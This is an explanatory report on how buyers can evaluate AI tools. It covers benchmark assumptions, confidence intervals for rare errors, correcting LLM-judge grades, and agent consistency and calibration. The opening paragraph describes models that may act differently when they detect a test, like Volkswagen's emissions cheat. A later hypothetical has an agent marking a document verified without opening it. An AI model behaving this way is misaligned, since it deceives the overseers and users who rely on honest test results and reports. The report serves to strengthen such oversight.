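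Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A language model could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it, for instance if its developers mostly rewarded good conduct on tasks that looked like tests. This matters most for systems that might break rules to finish a task, and probably less for one that drafts summaries. Testers can reduce the risk by using records with ordinary names, dates and clutter, and by later comparing the results with those from shadow deployment.

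Most benchmarks also test one model at a time, but an organisation may use many AI agents that can see one another's work. In Raman and colleagues' terms, testing one model at a time relies on the task assumption that the agent works alone. That assumption holds for the hypothetical hospital group's tool if it drafts each summary separately, but it would not hold for a bank whose agents check customers' documents together and can read each other's completed files. If one agent marked a document as verified without opening it, the others might rely on that false record, and tests of single agents would not reveal this. The bank would need to test the agents together, and could plant a false record to see whether any of them noticed it.

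### Writing down a benchmark's assumptions

Raman and colleagues propose that the designers of each benchmark fill in a "BenchmarkCard", a short form that states what the test assumes. A buyer then notes which assumptions hold in its own workplace. For the hospital group and an invented benchmark of discharge summaries, the result might look like this:

| Question | Benchmark designers' answer | Does this hold in the hospital group? |
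|---|---|---|
| Who made the test cases? | Researchers, from tidy records at one hospital | No. Some wards keep long, disorganised records |
| Do the cases contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly. Some test results may never reach the notes |
| Does the system answer once or hold a conversation? | It answers once | Yes |
| Does the test treat the output as final? | Yes | No. A clinician corrects and signs the draft |
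| What does the score measure? | Share of facts that match a doctor's summary | No. The group needs the number of severe errors per signed summary |

The group could address the first two mismatches by testing the tool on its own records. The fourth depends on what clinicians do with a draft, so the group would have to observe them at work. Raman and colleagues recommend this order, checking task assumptions first and then running studies or trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most. If no benchmark resembles the intended use, the cards at least make that clear before anyone relies on a score.

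The team has not yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve decisions, and the cards depend on designers knowing and admitting what their tests leave out. Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that testing task assumptions takes only a few workplace samples. These may reveal that real records are messier than test records, but they would rarely contain a severe error that occurs once in thousands of cases. A system's benchmark and workplace scores could also both show the same intolerable rate of wrong doses, so agreement between them does not make the system safe, though the team suggests at one point that it does.

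### Scoring a benchmark's own failure modes

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies risk analysis to the benchmarks themselves. Its method, BenchRisk, defines a failure mode as anything about a benchmark that could lead a user to a wrong conclusion about a model. The team studied 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes and 196 ways to reduce them. BenchRisk gives each benchmark separate scores for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity (how well the test keeps its value over time).

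Each failure mode starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points for the risk its precautions remove. One failure mode is that developers can run the test as often as they like and tune their models to it. Its severity is 0.8, so its initial risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A benchmark that restricts such runs reduces the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and earns 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, earned these points, while WinoGrande, a public test of language and common sense, earned none. All 26 benchmarks had significant remaining risk in at least one of the five areas.

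A buyer can turn the list of failure modes into questions for a supplier. The scores are less reliable, because they depend on expert estimates of severity and likelihood and on what the benchmark's designers have published. When five of the team's members separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Adding up points can also hide a serious weakness, as a risk priority number can. A benchmark that reduces five risks by 0.2 each earns 1 point, while one that eliminates a single risk of 0.9 earns 0.9. A high score means only that the benchmark is a sound source of evidence in general, so a hospital would still have to check that it covers discharge summaries.

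### Keeping the test data hidden

Developers cannot train on test items that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. NIST applies this idea in the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme it launched in July 2026. Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and plans to publish scores with their statistical uncertainty. These scores would let buyers compare products directly, as would the shared tests that FDA is considering.

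The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's announcement describes all three tests as image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none of them would help the hospital group choose a tool that writes summaries. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified data, but has given no dates for the later phases. The group could propose a discharge-summary task, although NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase.

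Hidden data also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions or the answer key, and they protect only against contamination. A secret exam on medical facts still leaves out the hospital's record system and the clinician who signs the draft. The group can get much of the same protection by withholding its own test records from suppliers, provided that its contract forbids them to store or train on any records that pass through their servers during testing.

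## Measuring an error rate and its uncertainty

The hypothetical hospital group runs the discharge tool on the records of 3,000 past patients, and clinicians find severe errors in three of the drafts. The observed rate is 0.1%, but another 3,000 patients might have produced one such error or six. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with this result, runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. At 100,000 summaries a year, that is about 20 to 290 drafts with a severe error.

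Even the lower figure is twice the group's tolerance of ten a year. But that tolerance applies to summaries a clinician has corrected and signed, so the test rules out using the tool unsupervised and does not show whether the group should use it with review.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients the group tested, not for a biased sample, related cases or errors that the clinicians missed.

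### Drawing the sample

The safest way to start is to draw cases at random from the real workload, such as all of last year's discharges. The pool should include weekend discharges, very long stays and records for which the tool fails to produce a draft. If staff pick cases they remember, or the supplier picks tidy ones, no formula can correct the resulting estimate.

A random draw will contain few cases from small groups. Suppose a benefits agency sends 50,000 letters a year, of which 1,000 are in a minority language. A random sample of 1,000 letters would include only about 20 of those. The agency therefore tests 500 letters of each kind, and finds serious errors in five of the majority-language letters (1%) and 40 of the others (8%). Pooling them would give 4.5%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many minority-language letters. The agency has to weight each rate by its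 share of the real workload:

overall rate = 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 8% = 1.14%

Unequal weights make the overall figure less precise. Each majority-language letter in the sample stands for 98 real ones and each of the others for two. A standard approximation gives the effective sample size, where *w* is the number of real letters that each tested letter represents:

effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

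The 1,000 letters measure the overall error rate about as precisely as 520 random ones would, but they give the agency 500 minority-language letters to examine instead of 20.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a more elaborate version every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how software gives each item a risk score and selects high-scoring, widely viewed items more often. The calculation then divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection. Because the score affects only which items get checked, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection, including those with low risk scores.

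A hospital could use the same method to oversample patients who take blood thinners or whose records are unusually long.

### Calculating the interval

The best-known formula for *k* failures in *n* cases, with an observed rate *p* = *k*/*n*, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The normal approximation for a 95% confidence interval works badly when failures are rare. For three errors in 3,000 drafts, it gives an interval of −0.01% to 0.21%, although an error rate cannot be negative. For zero errors, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the tool can never fail. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 cases per test, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

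They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which at 95% confidence is

(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

For the hospital group, this gives 0.03% to 0.29%. The group's own figures come from a third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the error rate at which the chance of three or fewer errors is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the chance of three or more is 2.5%. Bowyer and colleagues note that this interval is usually wider than necessary, which is tolerable when the errors are severe.

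If a test finds no failures at all, the calculation is simpler. Suppose each case fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also shows how many cases a buyer needs to test:

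| Rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 | About 470 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

These are minimum test sizes, and a good system can easily fail a test this small. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is half that, the system will still make at least one error in 3,000 cases about 78% of the time. A buyer should plan for a larger test and set its size in advance, because testers who stop as soon as the results look good will understate the error rate.

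To show that the model meets the hospital group's tolerance of 1 in 10,000, testers would need almost 30,000 drafts without a severe error. *Artificial Authority* cites a study in which physicians took about ten minutes to grade a clinical summary. At that pace, one reader would need about 5,000 hours to grade the drafts, so testers use other methods to estimate how often the rarest failures occur.

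### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A test can be used to estimate two kinds of accuracy, which have different margins of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the kind from which the test was drawn.

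Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 90 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, because running the test again would give the same result. But its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. A hospital needs to know the generalized accuracy, since its future patients will not be the ones in the test.

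Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which other sciences already use. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a language model answers a question correctly depends on two quantities:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The statistician treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population and estimates them together with the abilities of all the models tested. Results from one model then help show how hard a question is for the others.

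The team applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the mixed models and simpler methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of language models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore choose the higher-scoring product for an advantage that might disappear on new questions.

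The mixed models also revealed patterns that an average hides. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly predicted how hard each question was for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%. Their results were more consistent when a question was repeated in the table-reading task than in the logical-fallacy task, but varied more from question to question. A hospital that found the table-reading pattern in its own tests could look for the records that repeatedly cause errors and avoid using the tool on them.

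Mixed models require more assumptions than a simple average, although statisticians can check some of them. Generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark.

### Related cases and repeated runs

The formulas for the interval assume that the cases are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision) for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

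For groups of equal size, the loss is approximately

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. A study at the Mayo Clinic shows how this can affect medical evidence. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, compared a judge's grades with physicians' on 1,285 exchanges between patients and a chatbot, and reported agreement of 93.1%, with an interval from 91.7% to 94.5%. The exchanges came from only 112 patients, about 11 each, but the team calculated the interval as if they were independent. With even a modest correlation of 0.1, the effective number would be about 630 and the interval would run from roughly 91% to 95%.

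The hospital group included each patient only once, which avoided the most obvious problem. Drafts from one ward may still share a fault if the ward uses an unusual template for its notes, so the group should also calculate the interval treating wards as clusters.

Running the tool several times on one record adds even less. If testers run each of *n* cases *K* times, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

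variance = (variation between cases + variation between runs / *K*) / *n*

More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's illustration, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. Suppose a tester runs a tool ten times on each of 300 records and finds no errors in the 3,000 drafts. If one record in 100 contains an abbreviation that the tool always misreads, there is still about a 5% chance that none of the 300 records contains it. The test can therefore rule out such a fault only if it affects more than about 1% of records, the same limit as with one run per record. Repeated runs are mainly useful for measuring how much the output varies, which is worth testing for its own sake.

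Buyers comparing two tools can measure the difference more precisely, without more test runs, by running both on the same cases. Miller recommends analysing the difference case by case, because a hard case tends to lower both tools' scores, so its effect partly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

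### Correcting for the graders' mistakes

A measured error rate also depends on who marks the outputs. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee graded 640 answers to questions about eyes. They agreed on accuracy for 83.8% of the answers and on completeness for 79.5%. If the hospital group's clinicians noticed only 80% of severe errors, the three they found would suggest a true rate of about 0.13%, and both ends of the interval would rise by a quarter. The group can estimate the share of errors its clinicians notice by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many they find.

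LLM judges are much cheaper than clinicians, so testers can use them on far more outputs. The study cited in *Artificial Authority* found that a judge took 22 seconds per summary. But the share of outputs that a judge flags is usually a biased estimate of the error rate, because it leaves out the errors the judge misses and includes good outputs that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = share of errors found × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

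Rearranging gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (share of errors found − false alarm rate)

Suppose a bank has a judge grade 10,000 chatbot answers, and the judge flags 3.0% of them. On answers that experts have already graded, the judge finds 80% of the errors and clears 98% of the good answers, so its false alarm rate is 2%. The corrected rate is

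(0.030 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0128, or about 1.3%

The 10,000 answers contain about 128 errors. The judge flags 103 of them, along with 197 good answers, so about two thirds of its 300 flags are false alarms.

The corrected figure is itself uncertain, because the bank only estimated the judge's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the bank had tested the judge on 1,000 good answers and 100 wrong ones, a simplified version of the paper's formula would give an interval of about 0.1% to 2.5% for the true rate. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the judge's false alarm rate, so grading extra good answers would narrow the interval more than finding extra wrong ones.

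False alarms matter most when errors are rare. As Dobi and colleagues point out, if one output in 1,000 is bad and the judge wrongly flags one good output in 1,000, about half its flags are false. Pinterest reports the measured rate uncorrected until the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of it, and then applies the correction. In the bank's case, the false alarm rate is two thirds of the measured rate.

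*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to convert a tolerated error rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate. With the bank's judge, a tolerance of 1% becomes a limit of 2.78%. The hospital group's tolerance of 0.01% would become a limit of 2.008%, which no realistic test could distinguish from the 2% flag rate of a tool that made no severe errors.

Human graders alone may then give a more precise estimate. Lee and colleagues compared using a given number of expert grades to measure the error rate directly with using the same number to calibrate a judge that grades unlimited outputs. By their formula, direct measurement is better when the error rate is below about 6% if the judge is right 95% of the time on both good and bad outputs, and below about 1% if it is right 99% of the time on both.

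A calibration can also give wrong results when a buyer reuses it for another product. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a correction that used one calibration for both put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any advantage. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's two accuracy figures for each model and weakening the conclusion when those figures are poor. PPI++, a method that starts from the experts' grades and gives a poor judge little weight, performed better but still overstated Gemma's lead.

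Every correction also depends on the experts' grades. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that mistakes in those grades distort the judge's estimated accuracy and therefore the corrected rate. The reference labels may be wrong where the judge is right. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged but the labels had counted as free of a planted error. None was a clear false alarm, and 22 contained some other error. With only 25 cases, though, the rule of three puts the upper limit on clear false alarms at about 12% of such flags.

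### How well judges agree with experts

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Thirteen of the studies they examined reported raw agreement between judges and experts, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Ten reported Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

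A judge that passes every output gets a kappa of zero, no matter how often it agrees with the experts. The kappas ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. In one study, 80% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59. Another judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority 51% of the time, so the choice of reference also mattered.

Language models can agree closely with physicians about discharge summaries when the question is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), doctors chose three key facts for each of 30 patients, and ten language models voted on whether a draft contained them. For one of the two systems tested, the vote matched the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, while a single physician averaged 0.67. For the other system, the vote's kappa was 0.75. Such a panel could check whether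 a draft mentions a new diagnosis, but it would miss the omission of an important fact that no doctor had listed.

Judges do less well when they have to find the errors themselves. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on German hospital documents. In letters to cancer patients, the judges found between 13% and 90% of potentially harmful errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The best result left 10% undetected, with an interval from 5% to 18%, and came with many false alarms. In comparisons of discharge summaries, experts preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time, while one of the best-aligned judges did so 66.3% of the time. All six models were open-weight, so hospitals can run them on their own computers, and stronger commercial models may do better.

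A judge can also estimate the error rate accurately for one system and badly for another. In the Mayo Clinic study, the judge caught 322 of 357 wrong answers and wrongly flagged 50 of 928 good ones. Its estimate of the chatbot's error rate was 28.9%, close to the 27.8% found by physicians, because its missed errors and false alarms nearly cancelled out. If the same judge graded a chatbot that was wrong only 1% of the time, it would report an error rate of about 6%. A supplier's validation of a judge on an error-prone system therefore gives little assurance that the judge can measure the error rate of a much more accurate system.

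Pakull and colleagues think the best judges can be used to pick out texts for experts to read. A judge as accurate as the bank's would flag about 60 good drafts among the hospital group's 3,000, along with at least two of the three severe errors. Clinicians could read the flagged drafts in a day or two. But to estimate the error rate, they would also need to read a random sample of the drafts the judge had passed.

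### Rates hidden by the average

An overall rate can be accurate and still mislead if the errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose that 300 of the hospital group's 3,000 test patients took anticoagulants, and that all three severe errors were wrong doses of those medicines:

| Patients | Drafts tested | Severe errors | Observed rate | Range compatible with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
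| On anticoagulants | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Not on anticoagulants | 2,700 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 0.11% |

The observed error rate for patients on anticoagulants is ten times the average. If the risk were the same for everyone, all three errors would fall in that tenth of the patients only about once in 1,000 tests. The group could exclude these patients, or require a pharmacist to check the drafts written for them, and still use the tool for the rest.

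The evidence would be weaker if the group had noticed the pattern only after comparing dozens of subgroups, since some subgroup will usually look bad by chance. Testers should therefore list the subgroups that matter before they see the results and check any unexpected pattern on new cases.

A model may also be less safe for a small group of patients than an error-free result suggests. If 60 of the test patients had kidney failure and none of their drafts contained a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. To rule out a rate above 1%, evaluators would have to test about 240 more such patients and find no severe errors.

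## Testing consistency, robustness and the model's sense of its own errors

An error rate does not show whether the errors follow a pattern. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time might fail on the same records every time, or on different records each day. It might do worse when someone rewords a request, and it might state its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. A buyer needs to know these things to choose suitable safeguards.

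### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and applied them to AI agents that use tools like a web browser or a customer database.

| Dimension | Meaning | How the team measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same task gives the same result each time | Run each task five times and compare the outcomes, the actions taken and the cost |
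| Robustness | Small changes in conditions do little harm | Reword instructions, change data formats or make tools fail, then divide the new success rate by the original one |
| Predictability | Stated confidence shows which results to trust | Ask the agent for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each task and compare it with the outcome |
| Safety | Violations of rules are few and mild | Have an LLM judge look for broken rules in the record of each run and grade their severity |

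The consistency of outcomes on a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures how alike the outcomes are, whether or not they are successes. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, so a buyer should read this score alongside the success rate.

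### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

The team first tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and late 2025. It ran more than 500 tests on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. Accuracy rose steadily over the period in which the models were released, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and it improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA.

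The size of this gap depends partly on how the team built its scores. The team designed the scores so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them, and some robustness scores were already close to their maximum. But the team chose its measures before running the experiments, so it could not have picked them to suit the result.

The final version of the study covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026. According to the tracker, the new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Scores also differ between tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a hospital could not use either figure to judge how consistently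 the model writes summaries.

The update also fixed the consistency formula, which had given zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed and so made the early scores too low. It fixed a second fault that had made it possible for some agents to find GAIA's answers in a file or online.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the objection that it will matter less whether failures are predictable once they are rare enough. They say that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents are on course to reach it. The hypothetical hospital group's tolerance of one severe error in 10,000 summaries falls within that range.

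Newer models do much better on simple tasks but still make occasional errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, but its estimated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each was 92.4%. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%. Every prompt included had been failed by at least one earlier model, so error rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower.

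### The arithmetic of repeated runs

If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p*^*k*, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out. At 90% per run, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

An agent that has to complete eight steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would therefore finish fewer than half its jobs correctly.

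By the same arithmetic, a system with a 90% success rate on a task will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time, so a few good runs are weak evidence of reliability. Even after 20 successes in a row, the upper bound on a system's failure rate for a task is about 14%.

The formula does not apply across a set of tasks if the same tasks fail every time. Suppose a system always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its success rate is also 90%, but if a tester picks one of the ten at random and repeats it eight times, the chance of eight successes is 90%, whereas the formula gives 43%.

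### Fixed failures and random failures

Two current systems can have almost the same success rate but very different patterns of failure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each agent tried every task 20 times, and software checked whether the right records had changed.

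| Result | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all runs | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks failed in all 20 runs | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 129 | 408 |

A buyer could give GPT-6 Astra the kinds of task it always passed and leave the rest to staff. That would be much harder with Kimi-K3, which had mixed results on 80% of the tasks.

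Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also argues that errors are easier to manage when they are predictable. If an insurer's tool always misreads handwritten claim forms, which make up 10% of the total, staff can process those forms themselves and leave the rest to the tool. If it misreads a random 10% of all forms, staff can't predict which ones, so they have to check every form or accept the errors.

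However, repetition can reduce random failures. If the insurer runs the second tool three times on each form and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls from 10% to at most 2.8%:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

This works only if the errors are independent and the answers are easy to compare, as with a date or an amount. It would not work for an agent that pays out a refund on each run.

The better model may also depend on whether the buyer can check several attempts. In the programming tests of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A team with automatic tests to pick out good attempts might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a team that can use only one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

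Failures that recur in every run can also be hard to predict. Kelly and colleagues found that about half the shortfall in their strictest score came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, yet models often passed close variants of those prompts. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three for 11 in total. A buyer who tested only those three would miss the failure, while one who excluded the whole topic would lose many correct answers.

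To find failures that recur on the same records, the hospital group could run its tool several times on past records. This would separate variation between records from variation between runs, as in Keller and colleagues' models. If the records that repeatedly produce errors share a feature, such as an old template for nursing notes, the group could confirm the pattern on new records and then exclude records with that feature.

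Testers should compare the details of repeated runs as well as the general approach. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order but 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. A payment agent with this pattern might always open the correct payment form but enter different amounts.

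### Twenty scripts for one analysis

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues measured how much a model's work can vary on a single task. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and collected 20 separate scripts. Each script had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 partly simulated datasets, for which the organisers knew the true effects.

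| Scripts | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Did not run |
| 5 | Enormous errors, typically from 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations |
| 4 | Less extreme errors, but worse than the experts' entries |
| 8 | Errors similar to those of middle-ranking experts |

For comparison, statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The three scripts that did not run were probably the least dangerous, because anyone would have noticed the failure. An analyst should also notice an error of billions, but might accept a wrong result that looks plausible in size.

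All eight of the better scripts used an existing software package, while the nine others that ran tried to program a different method from scratch, so the failures were not entirely random. An instruction to use the package might have prevented the worst errors, though Perrett and colleagues did not test this. They argue that writing such an instruction takes expertise, so the improvement would be partly due to the user.

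The comparison with human experts is of limited use. The nine original entries came from teams of statisticians with doctorates who had chosen to compete, so they do not show how well an ordinary bank analyst would do. The study also compares variation between experts with variation across one model's attempts, without measuring how much a single expert's work would vary over 20 attempts.

The study covers one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. With only 20 scripts, the true share with enormous errors could be from about 9% to 49%. Still, the sample is enough to show that one good script from that model was poor evidence that the next would be good.

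### Changing the conditions

On the Princeton tracker, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 when tools fail at random, but only two do when testers reword the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some of the changes an agent would encounter in deployment.

Clinicians would not type instructions into the hospital group's tool, so differences between records matter more there. Testers could change the order of the notes, write dates in another format or replace "warfarin" with a brand name. The draft should contain the same facts each time.

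They should also cut off the laboratory feed for some test records. A good draft would state that the results are missing instead of leaving them out.

### Calibration and handing cases to a person

A system is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Good calibration alone does not help anyone find the errors. A system that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

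Testers therefore measure discrimination too. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A perfect system scores 1 and random confidence scores about 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the system that always states 90% would score 0.09.

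If the discrimination is good enough, the system can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This reduces coverage, the share of cases it answers itself, in return for a lower error rate. Suppose a benefits agency tests a tool on 1,000 past questions about eligibility:

| Minimum confidence to answer | Answered by the tool | Passed to staff | Wrong answers released | Error rate among released answers |
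|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 70% | 900 | 100 | 27 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 700 | 300 | 7 | 1.0% |
| 98% | 400 | 600 | 2 | 0.5% |

Raising the minimum from 90% to 98% would stop five more wrong answers but give staff another 300 questions. The agency would also have to measure how many of the errors its staff catch.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

The agency could choose the minimum by conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the average rate of a chosen kind of error. Here the error is releasing a wrong answer. The agency grades a set of calibration cases and picks the lowest minimum confidence for which

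(wrong answers released + 1) / (calibration cases + 1) ≤ tolerated rate.

With a tolerated rate of 1%, a minimum of 70% fails because 28/1,001 is 2.8%. A minimum of 90% passes because 8/1,001 is 0.8%. The method works even if the tool's confidence is badly calibrated, but the tool may then have to pass on most of its cases.

The guarantee limits the chance that the tool answers a new case wrongly, counting cases passed to staff in the total. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this differs from the error rate among the answers the tool gives. If the tool answers 70% of cases, a 1% limit allows about 1.4% of its answers to be wrong. A tool that answered only 2% of cases and got half of them wrong would also meet the limit.

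The method assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning they could have come in any order from the same workload. A new benefit rule, a different group of claimants or a model update can break this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across cases, so the rate could be much higher for claimants who write in a minority language.

For rare errors, the method needs a lot of data. At the hospital group's tolerance of 1 in 10,000, clinicians would have to grade at least 9,999 drafts and find no severe error among those the tool released. A 95% upper bound would require nearly 30,000. The method needs fewer because its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set could lead the group to choose a threshold that lets through more errors than it tolerates.

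### Whether current models recognise their own errors

The confidence that models state does carry some information about whether their answers are correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports tests of four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on four sets of questions. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the model abstained more often on questions it had answered wrongly than on those it had answered correctly.

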